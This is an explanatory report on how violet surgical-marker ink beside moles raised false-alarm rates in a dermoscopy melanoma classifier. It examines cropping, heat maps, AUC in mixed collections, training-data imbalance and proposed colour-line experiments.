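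A higher threshold for marked pictures would therefore have removed some of the false alarms, but removing all of them would have risked missing melanomas. The nevus that scored 0.981 would have remained a false alarm even at a threshold of 0.95. The AUC of 0.922 also comes from a comparison in which every melanoma was marked. In a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, a marked nevus may be ranked against an unmarked melanoma, whose score ink has not raised. The illustrated nevus, when marked, would outrank the melanoma that the program missed, which scored below 0.5 without ink.

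### What cropping did

Cropping removed the false alarms that ink had caused and most of the others. After cropping, 3 of the 107 nevi scored above the threshold, compared with 58 in the marked pictures and 17 in the original unmarked ones. The number of pairs in which a nevus outscored a melanoma fell to about 17.

The program also detected all 23 melanomas in the cropped pictures, including the one it had missed in the unmarked set. Cropping lowered the scores of nevi and raised the score of at least one melanoma above 0.5, so the program separated the two groups better than in any other set.

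At least 14 nevi that the program had flagged in unmarked pictures scored below the threshold after cropping. Cropping must therefore have done more than undo the effect of the ink, which would have returned the results to roughly those of the unmarked pictures.

### Where the network responded

The classifier rated marked nevi as more suspicious, but the scores don't show which part of the picture was responsible. To find out, the group made heat maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the classifier's output.

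They used a method called vanilla gradient backpropagation, which reuses the calculation from training. For a heat map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation gives the change in the output for a slight change in each pixel. If *S* is the network's output for melanoma and *x* is the value of one pixel, the importance of that pixel is

|∂*S*/∂*x*|,

the size of the change in *S* per unit of change in *x*. The computer works backwards from the output through the layers to obtain this number for every pixel at once, then displays the numbers as colours. "Vanilla" means the plain version of the method, without the smoothing or filtering that later variants add.

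In nevi that became false alarms, the heat maps highlighted the ink. The paper concludes that the blue markings, as it calls the violet lines, were associated with the higher rate of false alarms. The heat maps show which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not whether those pixels raise or lower the score, because the formula drops the sign of the change. The paired scores show that scores rose when the moles were marked. Together, the heat maps and paired scores make it much harder to argue that the rise came from some unnoticed difference in how the doctors photographed the moles the second time.

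Heat maps are still indirect evidence. They describe the effect of very small changes to the pixels, but removing a line of ink is a large change, and a network may respond to it differently. Each map also covers a single picture, so the maps do not measure how much of the average rise in scores came from the ink.

FotoFinder now offers a heat map to customers who send their pictures to the company's server, but not in the version that runs on a clinic's own computer. According to the 2024 manual, red areas counted most towards the score and blue areas least, and the map can help a doctor see whether "possible interfering factors in the image affect the result".

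With ink beside them, 49 of the 107 nevi still scored below the melanoma threshold, so the network had not simply learned to call every mole marked with violet ink a melanoma. Its response may have depended on the amount of ink, how close the line came to the mole or what the mole looked like. The group compared one marked picture of each nevus with one unmarked picture and did not vary these features one at a time, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

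## What does the fall in score after cropping prove?

The fall in score after cropping is weaker evidence that ink raises the score than the earlier rise, which came after the Heidelberg doctors drew beside a mole. They deliberately changed only one thing when they added the ink, but cropping the picture changed several at once.

### One mole, two photographs

For the nevi, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* was an experiment, because the doctors added the ink themselves and compared each nevus with and without it. The abstract calls the work a cross-sectional analysis, a term that usually means observing patients without intervening.

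Other things may also have differed, because the marked photograph always came second. Rubbing the skin with a pen can redden it. The doctor lifts the lens and puts it back, perhaps pressing harder, which squeezes blood out of small vessels and makes red areas paler. The doctor may also move the mole off-centre to get the ink into view. If the camera adjusts colour automatically, violet ink could alter the colours of the whole picture, including the mole. The ink would then still be the cause, but partly by changing the mole's apparent colour.

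Zimmermann and colleagues' repeat photographs make chance an unlikely explanation. But nobody rubbed a pen on the skin between those photographs, so they do not rule out that the marking itself changed the skin.

The digital-ink check is the cleanest causal test in the study, although the group ran it to justify using Photoshop on the melanomas. If the group painted on the unmarked photograph, as the design implies, the two pictures differed only in the added ink, with no second exposure, pressure from the pen or change of framing. The mean score of the 20 nevi still rose from 0.15 to 0.59, at least as much as with real ink, so there is no sign that reddened skin or a shifted lens produced the effect.

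Editing can leave traces, such as unnaturally sharp edges or changes from saving the file again. Painting strokes in the colour of the surrounding skin would have tested whether these traces affect the score. They probably don't explain a rise of 0.44, especially since real ink had a similar effect without any editing. The two comparisons have different weaknesses but gave nearly the same result, which is good evidence that ink raised this network's scores.

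### What else cropping changed

Cropping removed the ink along with the skin around the lesion and anything else on it, such as hairs or a ruler. It also enlarged the lesion, because a network of this kind takes pictures of a fixed size and the software has to stretch a cropped picture to fit. If the crop keeps the middle half of the width and height, the lesion covers four times as many pixels, and a line of pigment four pixels wide becomes eight pixels wide. Filters that respond to lines of a certain width may then respond differently.

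The skin around a lesion can also carry medical information. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021), a study from the German Cancer Research Center, notes that sun-damaged skin and extra blood vessels around a lesion are linked to a higher risk of skin cancer. A classifier may have learned to use these signs, which cropping also removes.

Cropped nevi scored lower on average than the unmarked originals (0.03 against 0.16), so the other changes made by cropping also lowered the scores. Comparing the cropped images only with the marked ones would not have shown this.

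Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a much more elaborate edit in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They used an image generator to make dermoscopic pictures in which they could turn one feature up or down, then scored the pictures with melanoma classifiers. When they turned up pigmentation, a separate program that rated the pictures measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation and 7.2 in blue-whitish veil, a different feature. They concluded that a classifier's response reflects everything the edit changed, which also applies to cropping.

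Cropping had unpredictable effects when the German Cancer Research Center group cut black corners off pictures from a Portuguese hospital. The group had trained one set of classifiers on a collection with few stray objects and another on ISIC pictures, which contain many more. Cropping raised the first set's specificity from 30.9% to 65.8% and hardly affected its sensitivity. The second set's specificity rose only from 85.4% to 89.4%, while its sensitivity fell from 82% to 67.5%. The group suspected that both sets had learned to associate black corners with melanoma, but could not rule out that the scores changed because cropping altered the resolution, distorted the image or removed part of the lesion.

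The cause of the extra improvement in the Heidelberg nevi is unknown, but the group could have made the role of the ink clearer by also cropping each unmarked photograph to the same frame as its marked counterpart. If the two cropped pictures had scored alike, that would have shown that the difference between the full pictures came from outside the frame, where the ink was. If the marked one had still scored higher, that would have shown that something inside the frame, such as redness or a colour cast, contributed.

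### Erasing ink instead of cutting it away

Inpainting software can also remove ink by replacing only the inked pixels with an estimate of the skin underneath. The lesion stays the same size, and the hairs and most of the surrounding skin remain. The Heidelberg group did not try this, so their cropping result does not show how erasing the ink would have affected the score.

Inpainting has its own weakness, because the software can only estimate what was under the mark. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a network, trained on pictures without dark corners, that classified almost every lesion as melanoma when the pictures had large dark corners. Filling in the corners raised its specificity from 0.01 to 0.50, so it still misclassified half of the benign lesions. The filling may have been imperfect, or the network might have misclassified those lesions even if the pictures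 had never had dark corners. Testing it on photographs of the same lesions taken without dark corners would separate these explanations.

The Heidelberg nevi were also photographed without ink, and those photographs are better than any erased picture because they show the real skin. Erasing the ink would be more useful for old pictures of marked lesions that were never photographed unmarked. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) provides part of what that test needs, because its annotators marked by hand the exact pixels covered by each ink mark in ISIC's 2019 collection. The Heidelberg experiment covers only violet ink beside the lesion, but the annotators found black, purple, green, red and blue marks. Some of these could lie on the lesion itself, where cropping can't remove them without cutting into the lesion.

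### Would a higher threshold have been enough?

The AUC of 0.922 with ink is high enough that a higher threshold might have recovered some specificity. But the ranking was also worse, with a nevus scoring higher than a melanoma in about 192 pairs. Since there were only 23 marked melanomas, at least nine nevi must have scored higher than one or more of them. Any threshold low enough to detect all 23 would therefore have produced at least nine false alarms, for a specificity of at most 92%.

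The real figure could be much lower. The 23 marked melanomas had a mean score of 1.00 after rounding, so the true mean was at least 0.995 and the lowest score must have been above 0.88. The threshold could have been raised from 0.5 to 0.88 without missing any of them. But most of the nevi that ink had pushed over 0.5 probably also scored close to 1, so the higher threshold may have cleared few of them. A threshold chosen to fit these 23 melanomas could also miss others.

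Printed measuring scales had a more varied effect on a later version of the program. Winkler and colleagues tested six designs and found that four lowered specificity, one to 0%. Only two significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520. At 0.520 the ranking is hardly better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help. At least two designs lowered specificity without significantly lowering the AUC. Much of their harm may have been a shift in scores that a new threshold could correct, although a moderate loss of ranking can go undetected in a test with 23 melanomas.

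A mixture of marked and unmarked lesions can damage the ranking even if ink raises every score by the same amount. The ten invented lesions from the start of this report, with ink adding 0.20 to each marked lesion, give these AUCs:

| | Nevi unmarked | Nevi marked |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas unmarked | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Melanomas marked | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Marking all ten lesions leaves their ranking unchanged. Marking only the nevi moves them above several melanomas. Marking only the melanomas makes the classifier look perfect, even though it is no better at recognising melanoma.

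Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general rule. The AUC of a mixed collection is an average of the four values in such a table, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. If *p* is the share of melanomas with ink and *q* the share of nevi with ink, then

AUC = *pq*·A₁ + *p*(1 − *q*)·A₂ + (1 − *p*)*q*·A₃ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)·A₄,

where A₁ compares marked melanomas with marked nevi, A₂ marked melanomas with unmarked nevi, A₃ unmarked melanomas with marked nevi, and A₄ unmarked melanomas with unmarked nevi. If half the invented melanomas and half the invented nevi received ink at random, the expected AUC would be 0.91.

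Kallus and Zhou developed the measure to compare groups of people. They trained a score on American data about reoffending and found similar AUCs among Black defendants (0.74) and white defendants (0.70). But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the score ranked them correctly only 60% of the time. For the reverse pairing the figure was 81%, a difference that the AUCs within each group did not show.

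The Heidelberg study reports A₁ (0.922) and A₄ (0.969), but not A₃, the worst case for a clinic, in which the nevi are marked and the melanomas are not. This could happen if a clinic put dots beside a patient's moles for follow-up, then photographed a new and worrying lesion before anyone had drawn on it. As long as ink never lowers a melanoma's score, A₃ cannot be higher than 0.922. It could be lower, because at least 17 nevi outscored the one melanoma that the program missed when neither was marked, and at least 58 would have if only the nevi had been marked. The group could have calculated A₃ from the scores it already had, without taking new photographs.

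### How far the result reaches

The group confirmed that its nevi were benign by following them for two years without seeing a change. No pathologist examined them, so a slow-growing melanoma could in principle have been missed. This hardly weakens the finding about ink, because the marked and unmarked pictures show the same lesion, and the marked one would still have scored higher if the diagnosis were wrong.

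The choice of plainly benign nevi matters more, because doctors are more likely to outline moles that look odd, and ink could affect those differently. An odd mole may already score close to the threshold, so a small increase from the ink would cause a false alarm. But the program may also flag such a mole without ink, as it did with almost half of the benign lesions in the Queensland study. The 38-point fall in specificity therefore may not apply to the lesions doctors mark most often, and the fall for those lesions could be larger or smaller.

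The study included only 23 melanomas, all with digitally added ink, so it cannot establish how ink affects melanoma detection. Most of the patients had fair skin, against which violet stands out strongly, and the result may differ on darker skin. The researchers also tested only one version of one product.

Experts cropped the pictures by hand, which gave the classifier better crops than a hurried clinic might produce. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, consider an experienced dermatologist necessary for this, to avoid cutting away something important. Even an expert's outline may not suit a classifier. When the German Cancer Research Center group isolated lesions using a dermatologist's outlines instead of a program's, the specificity of classifiers trained on ISIC pictures fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, possibly because they had learned from lesions outlined by the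 program. The choice of outline can clearly affect the result, so the 97.2% specificity after cropping in Heidelberg is partly due to the people who did the cropping.

One author disclosed payments from FotoFinder, the program's manufacturer. This financial tie is less worrying than it would be if the main result had favoured the product, because that result revealed a serious fault. The cropping result is more favourable to the company, since it suggests that the program works very well once the user prepares the picture properly. Independent replication would be most valuable for the cropping result.

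### What a heat map can add

The group's heat-map method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A network's output depends on its pixels in a very complicated way, so they replace it, near one particular picture, with a simple sum:

*S* ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + constant.

Each *x* is a pixel value, and the map shows the sizes of the *w*s. Where a pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, the map uses the largest of the three sizes.

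The sum is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a network's melanoma output rises as a line gets darker, then levels off once the line is moderately dark. For a very dark line, the rate of change is zero, so the map is blank even though removing the line would lower the output a lot. The choice of output also matters, because a map of the raw melanoma number *m* can highlight pixels that raise *m* and the benign number *b* equally, which leaves the melanoma score unchanged.

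Maps can also highlight an object that the network ignores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag pasted onto the picture and compared them with networks that did not use it. They scored each map by how closely it matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On X-rays of hands, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for those that did not. On photographs of dogs, they scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not. Violet ink is also a conspicuous object with sharp edges, so a bright patch over it is weak evidence by itself that the network relies on the ink.

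The Heidelberg group used the maps in the way Adebayo and colleagues consider most defensible. They already suspected a visible object and examined pictures that contained it. A comparison map from a network known to be unaffected by ink would have strengthened the evidence. Rahman and colleagues built such controls for other explanation methods. They trained 16 classifiers to recognise a known feature and checked whether each method could identify it. Their picture-editing method succeeded with all 16, while a method that searches the network's internal activity for a concept succeeded with 11.

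A more sophisticated heat map would not necessarily help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that without further assumptions about the network or data, two popular families of methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at detecting whether a network relies on an irrelevant feature. They recommend changing the feature and running the network again, many times if necessary. The Heidelberg group did this when it scored the same moles with and without ink.

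Adebayo and colleagues quantify that kind of test. They take pictures that a network does not assign to a given class, add the suspect object, and measure the share that switch to that class. In their experiments, they treated a network as reliant on the object if the share was above 85% and as not reliant if it was below 10%. Between 46% and 64% of the nevi that Moleanalyzer-Pro had not flagged became false alarms with ink, so the program falls between those two thresholds.

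## Why did ink raise the score?

Ink could have raised the scores in at least three ways. The network may have learned from its training images that ink accompanies melanoma (learned association). It may respond to violet ink as it does to the blue or dark pigment of a melanoma (resemblance). Or its training images may have included so little ink that ink affects its output unpredictably (unfamiliar input).

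These explanations predict different things. If the network learned to associate ink with melanoma, ink must have been more common beside melanomas than beside nevi in its training pictures, and ink should not affect the scores of a network trained without that imbalance. If ink raises the score because it resembles melanoma, the colour and shape of a mark should matter, regardless of who drew it or why. A blue-grey smear that no surgeon would draw should then raise the score, and a bright green line should not. If the cause is that ink is unfamiliar, it should raise some scores and lower others, and the effect should shrink as more ink is included in the training pictures, whatever the diagnoses.

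The best-known explanation is that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink appeared more often in its training images of melanomas than of benign lesions. This is still the Heidelberg group's hypothesis, because the training images are proprietary. Other writers have repeated it so widely that it can be mistaken for a finding. Researchers have produced the same error in other networks by deliberately training them on images with this imbalance. Their results show that the imbalance can cause the error, but not that it was present in Moleanalyzer-Pro's training images.

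### Ink in the ISIC archive

Public data give little support to the explanation that ink simply appears more often beside melanomas. In the ISIC archive, ink appears in 52 of 2,169 melanoma pictures (2.4%) and 214 of 9,303 nevus pictures (2.3%). In the invented collection of a thousand lesions, ink was six times as common beside melanomas and raised a score from 0.20 to 0.60. In the archive it is 1.04 times as common, which by the same calculation would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.207.

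The Heidelberg group replies that the program's other training images may differ from those in the archive, which is quite possible. Even if the developers used all 11,472 of these images, they would be less than a tenth of the more than 120,000 in the training set, and a strong imbalance in the rest could easily outweigh them.

The group also suggests that ink may raise the score only in combination with other features. A simple count can miss such an effect, as another hypothetical collection shows.

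| | Melanomas | Nevi | Share that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-looking, marked | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| Plain-looking, unmarked | 13 | 637 | 2% |
| Odd-looking, unmarked | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| All lesions | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The doctors here marked only plain-looking lesions, and did so more often when something in the patient's history worried them. Overall, ink appears beside 7% of melanomas and 7% of nevi, but among plain-looking lesions, a marked one is five times as likely to be melanoma as an unmarked one. A network that combines ink with appearance could learn to raise the scores of plain moles, like the Heidelberg nevi, when they have a line beside them.

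Someone could look for this pattern in the archive by comparing marked and unmarked lesions of similar appearance, although dividing the 52 marked melanomas into groups would leave few in each. Until then, both replies are reasonable, but they defend the hypothesis with something nobody has measured, and learned association has little direct evidence from real training pictures.

Better counts are becoming possible. In *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Buler, Buler and colleagues (2026) released 57,630 labels for artifacts (things in the picture other than the lesion or skin, such as rulers and fluid) in an ISIC collection from 2018. They found that artifacts differed significantly between types of lesion. These differences may still be small, because small differences can be significant in a large collection, and they may come from hair or rulers rather than ink.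 ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* gives every picture a score for the probability that it shows skin markings or pen ink, so anyone with the diagnoses could compare the scores of melanomas and nevi.

### Seven artifacts with weak correlations

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) looked for imbalances by manually inspecting 2,594 pictures from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They recorded seven artifacts: ink, rulers, hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles and coloured patches stuck to the skin. All seven correlated only modestly with malignancy.

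Bissoto, Valle and Avila had expected more, because the area around a lesion evidently helps networks guess the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment, Bissoto and other colleagues hid the lesion behind a black box covering at least 70% of the picture, and a network trained on what remained still reached an AUC of 0.71. When Bissoto, Valle and Avila also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training pictures, the AUC fell to 0.60.

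They offer two ways to reconcile these results. The first is that a network may combine many weak cues. Seven independent cues that each multiply the odds of melanoma by 1.3 would together multiply them by more than six. The second, which they think is more probable, is that the useful differences lie in cameras and procedures, and a network can detect them even though people can't see them.

Neither idea alone explains the Heidelberg result, because the other cues stayed the same when the doctors added ink. Hidden differences between clinics could still matter indirectly if ink in the training pictures was a clue to which clinic took them.

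Bissoto and colleagues also show that a network can easily detect ink. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.978 on ISIC pictures, and 0.814 even with 90% of each picture covered. A classifier could therefore use ink as a sign of melanoma if the two were associated in its training data. The ISIC-trained detector's AUC was lower on the Atlas, at 0.757, so what a network learns about ink in one collection may not apply to all ink.

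In another test, they chose a picture with an artifact and looked up the pictures that their diagnostic network represented most similarly. For a picture with ink, the closest matches included pictures without ink. The network seemed to respond to oval outlines, which ink, dark corners, gel bubbles and the border of a large lesion can all produce. This is an impression from a few selected examples, but it suggests that a circle drawn around a mole could affect a network through its shape as well as its colour.

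### A collection in which most pictures had ink

In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) compared several explanations on the same images. Their collection held 12,563 clinical images, and a pathologist had confirmed every diagnosis. Doctors had marked biopsy sites in ink, so ink was far more common in this collection than in the ISIC archive.

| Diagnosis | Pictures with ink |
|---|---|
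| Actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage) | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
| Other | 66% |
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless wart-like growth) | 58% |
| Nevus | 48% |

Ink was 1.2 times as common with melanomas as with nevi. A classifier could learn to associate ink with melanoma from a difference in this direction, but the difference is modest. It would raise a melanoma score of 0.20 to about 0.23 if melanoma and nevus were the only possible diagnoses. If the choice were between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, ink would be evidence against melanoma.

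To measure the effect of ink, Pfau and colleagues first had to identify the pixels it covered. They wrote rules that selected ink by hue and intensity, chose the best result by eye for each of 300 pictures, and trained a separate network on those results to produce ink masks (maps of the inked pixels) for the whole collection. They looked through the masks and judged about 95% to be as good as hand-drawn ones, though they had no hand-drawn masks for comparison.

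They then made a heat map for each picture and averaged its values over the ink:

saliency on ink = (1/*n*) · Σ *g*,

where *n* is the number of ink pixels and the sum adds up the heat map's value *g* at each of them. Averaging this over all the test pictures with one diagnosis shows how strongly ink affects the network for that diagnosis.

Pfau and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on three versions of the collection. The biased version kept the rates in the table. In the balanced version, about 66% of the pictures for each diagnosis had ink. The "ink-only" version contained only the 8,319 pictures in which the mask showed more than 100 pixels of ink, although the lesions are still visible in them. In the balanced and ink-only versions, the presence of ink gives no information about the diagnosis.

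Saliency on ink varied more between diagnoses in the network with biased training than in the other two versions. It was consistently high for melanoma, and possibly for nevi and seborrheic keratoses, even though doctors had marked carcinomas and actinic keratoses more often. A network that had learned only the marking rates should have associated ink mainly with the diagnoses marked most often.

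Pfau and colleagues suspected that ink made the network more likely to predict melanoma or seborrheic keratosis. If so, among pictures in which ink had a strong influence, the network should be more accurate on those two diagnoses and less accurate on all others. They sorted the test pictures by saliency on ink and measured accuracy as they included pictures with higher and higher values. They summarized the trends with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (τ = 0.81) and fell for the other diagnoses (τ = −0.89).

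This fits their suspicion, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each step includes all the pictures from the steps before it, which smooths the trend, and Pfau and colleagues grouped the two diagnoses after seeing that both had high saliency. The results also depend on the measure. When they counted how many of the most influential pixels lay on ink, instead of averaging, nevi stood out alongside melanoma, and one of their two kinds of heat map no longer showed a difference between biased and balanced training.

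### The case for resemblance to pigment

Pfau and colleagues considered three possible reasons why ink would count more towards melanoma than towards diagnoses that doctors mark more often: the marking rates, differences in how the ink looks, and a resemblance between the ink and the lesion.

Doctors might draw thicker or more elaborate lines around lesions that worry them. To test this, Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink in each picture of the ink-only version with that picture's average colour. Every picture contained ink, so a network trained on them could use only the ink's amount, colour, shape and position. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than naming the most common diagnosis every time, so the ink alone gave this network no useful information about the diagnosis. The test could not detect differences in the gap between the line and the lesion, because the lesion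 was no longer visible.

The marking rates explain part of the pattern, since saliency on ink varied less between diagnoses after balanced training. They do not explain why melanoma and seborrheic keratosis stood out. By ruling out other explanations, Pfau and colleagues arrive at the proposal that ink looks like skin pigment, which both lesions often contain in large amounts. They say future experiments must confirm this.

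This argument by exclusion holds only if it considers every possible cause. It also relies on heat maps, which can highlight a conspicuous line that a network hardly uses. Still, resemblance explains something that the marking rates cannot, and it would also explain the high saliency for nevi, which are pigmented too. Unfamiliar input is an unlikely cause here because two thirds of the training pictures contained ink.

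### Balanced sampling

Pfau and colleagues recommend balanced training as a remedy. The rule is that each diagnosis *c* should be as common among marked pictures as among unmarked ones:

P(*c* | ink) = P(*c* | no ink).

Developers can make ink equally common in pictures of melanomas and nevi by choosing which pictures to include, without editing any of them. The invented collections where doctors marked 30% of melanomas and 30% of nevi meet this condition.

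With balancing, the variance between diagnoses in saliency on ink fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). The test compared only seven diagnoses and so had little power. Balancing may have had an effect too small for the test to detect, or no effect at all.

Pfau and colleagues found a clearer contrast when they erased everything but the ink from the test pictures and compared the classifiers' diagnoses before and after. After biased training, the classifier gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the pictures. Some of those matches must be coincidence, because a classifier that gave every erased picture the same diagnosis would also match some of its earlier answers. After balanced training, the classifier switched to "Other" for 79% of the pictures, which is a more sensible answer when the lesion is missing. This supports learned association,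 since only the choice of training pictures differed.

The AUC, averaged over the diagnoses, was only slightly lower with balanced training (0.746) than with biased training (0.757). The biased classifier did slightly worse on marked pictures than on unmarked ones (0.744 against 0.773), while the balanced one did equally well on both.

Learned association and resemblance may therefore work together. The marking rates could determine how much a network relies on ink, and the ink's likeness to pigment could determine which diagnosis the network favours. The rarity of ink might even strengthen the effect of resemblance. When only 2.3% of nevi have ink, as in the ISIC archive, a network has few examples from which to learn that a violet line is not pigment, and misclassifying those few adds little to its training loss.

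### What colour can do

Violet ink has some of the features that doctors associate with melanoma. *Automated Skin Cancer Report Generation via a Knowledge-Distilled Vision-Language Model* describes the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use. A blue-whitish veil is one of its three major criteria, and the minor criteria include irregular streaks, and dots and globules. A surgical pen leaves bluish streaks and dots. A dermatologist immediately sees that these marks lie outside the mole, but a filter that responds to blue-grey pigment will respond to it anywhere in the picture.

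Indirect evidence suggests that colour has this much influence. *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2021) reports that small shifts in colour can change a classifier's diagnosis. A separate audit, described in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), used an image generator to make thousands of pairs of realistic images, one that a classifier judged benign and one it judged malignant. The differences within each pair indicated what had changed the classification. For one classifier, the influences included darker images and cooler (bluer) colour temperatures.

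These findings make resemblance a more plausible explanation, but they don't show that a network responds to violet as it does to melanoma. A colour shift also changes the lesion itself, whereas a line of ink beside a mole leaves the mole's pixels unchanged unless the camera adjusts the colours of the whole picture.

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) found in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that only 6 of 23 classifiers used the lesion's colour, while all nine melanoma classifiers of one type used its asymmetry and border. The 23 include each of the eight diagnoses of one large model, counted separately. For each feature, the researchers tested whether it was still associated with the classifier's output among lesions with the same true diagnosis. If it was, the classifier was probably using the feature or something closely tied to it. They ran three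 statistical tests and took the majority result.

The colour feature used a dermatologists' rule that counts how many of six colours appear in the lesion: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black. An entirely blue-grey lesion and an entirely light brown one would each count as one colour. A classifier could ignore this count and still respond strongly to blue, so the result is only weak evidence against the resemblance explanation.

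Reimers and colleagues also give one of the clearest likely examples of learned association. The ISIC archive contains thousands of pictures from a study of moles in children, many with large coloured patches stuck beside the mole. Every picture with a patch shows a benign lesion, and 22 of the 23 classifiers used the patches. The pictures with patches may differ in other ways, such as the look of a child's skin, and Reimers and colleagues did not photograph the same moles with and without a patch. Ink also differs from the patches in that it is almost equally common with melanomas and nevi in the archive.

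### Could ink simply confuse the network?

Changes to a picture much smaller than a thick violet line can alter a classifier's verdict. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, simple changes such as rotating the picture caused false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test collection. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) describes similar effects from changes that people hardly notice. Three methods of making the networks less sensitive to such changes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

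The nevi in the Heidelberg study cannot show whether ink tends to raise scores or changes them at random. Most scored close to 0 before they were marked and had little room to fall, so random changes would also have raised the average.

The melanomas are more informative because their scores started close to 1 and had room to fall. None fell below the threshold, whereas ink led the program to call at least 41 of the 90 nevi it had cleared melanoma. If the 22 melanomas it had detected were as likely to change classification as those nevi, the chance that none would change is less than one in 600,000. The comparison is imperfect because the ink on the melanomas was digital and their own features may have kept their scores high. Even so, the results do not look like random scatter.

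Unfamiliar input could still be the cause if it consistently shifts a network's scores in one direction. The network trained on images without dark corners may be an example. It classified almost every lesion as melanoma when the image had large dark corners, and it cannot have learned that association in training. The corners may have acted as unfamiliar input or resembled a large area of dark pigment.

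Printed measuring scales also lowered the program's specificity, although the camera adds them whether or not the doctor is worried, and they do not look much like a blue veil. This favours unfamiliar input as the explanation, unless certain scale designs came from clinics that contributed many melanomas to the training set. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* likewise found classifiers especially sensitive to added rulers and patches as well as ink.

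All three explanations are consistent with the Heidelberg nevi that stayed below the threshold with ink. Ink's effect on the score could depend on how it combined with the nevus's appearance, how closely a particular line resembled pigment, or unpredictable details of the image.

### Different inks on the same nevi

The most direct way to tell the explanations apart is to draw the same line beside the same nevi in different colours. The Heidelberg group could do this easily by painting each line digitally onto the 107 unmarked photographs, and could repeat the most important colours with real pens.

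| Colour of the line | Learned association | Resemblance | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violet | scores rise | scores rise | scores change, direction uncertain |
| Brown or blue-grey | little change | scores rise | little change |
| Bright green | little change | little change | scores change, direction uncertain |
| Colour of the surrounding skin | no change | no change | no change |

Testing violet marks alone would not show whether the classifier mistakes ink for part of a melanoma or has learned to associate ink with melanoma, because violet is the usual colour of surgical ink and is also close to the blue of a melanoma. Brown is more useful because it is common in moles and rare in surgical pens. If brown marks raised the score and green marks did not, that would favour resemblance. If only violet marks raised it, that would favour learned association. Some ISIC pictures contain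 green marks, and green would be a less reliable test if the training set included many of them. The experiment should also vary the shape of the marks, because a closed oval may resemble the border of a lesion in a way that a few dots do not.

Researchers could also test whether networks learn to associate ink with melanoma by training one on pictures without marked lesions, then using it to score the Heidelberg pairs. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei have already tested their own networks on these pairs. If ink still raised the scores, a learned association could not be the reason, because the network would never have seen ink beside a melanoma. If ink did not raise them, researchers could add marked melanomas to the same pictures and train a second network, which should then score inked lesions higher.

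Adding equal shares of marked melanomas and marked nevi to the training data would be a less decisive test. It would make ink familiar to the network, but the network could also learn to tell ink from pigment, so an improvement would fit both remaining explanations.

Training experiments on a new network can't establish what happened in Moleanalyzer-Pro, only what can happen. The test with coloured lines would examine the product itself, and it requires only the program and the photographs. To provide the missing evidence on whether the program learned to associate ink with melanoma, FotoFinder could count the marked melanomas and marked nevi in its training images and check whether, among lesions that otherwise looked alike, ink was more common beside melanomas.

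## Do other models respond to ink?

Other classifiers also respond to ink, but few researchers have measured the response as directly as the Heidelberg group, which photographed the same moles before and after a doctor drew beside them. Pfau and colleagues relied mainly on heat maps, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei ran their own networks on the Heidelberg pairs. Later studies mostly added artificial marks to pictures or searched a network's internal activity for signs of ink. These studies cover models with very different training, so if all of them responded to ink, the response would be hard to attribute to one company's training pictures.

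### One artifact at a time

In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi used a diffusion model to add one kind of artifact, such as ink or a ruler, to an existing dermoscopic picture. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. A classifier scores the picture with and without the artifact, and the change in score measures the classifier's response to it.

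Jin and Ghassemi studied three public collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2) and found that ink, rulers and patches affected the classifiers more than other artifacts did. A strong response is not necessarily a false alarm, because ink can raise or lower a score. If ink raises one nevus's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the average size of the change is 0.3 but the average change is zero. The Heidelberg result is more specific because it includes the direction of the change and the number of nevi that crossed the threshold.

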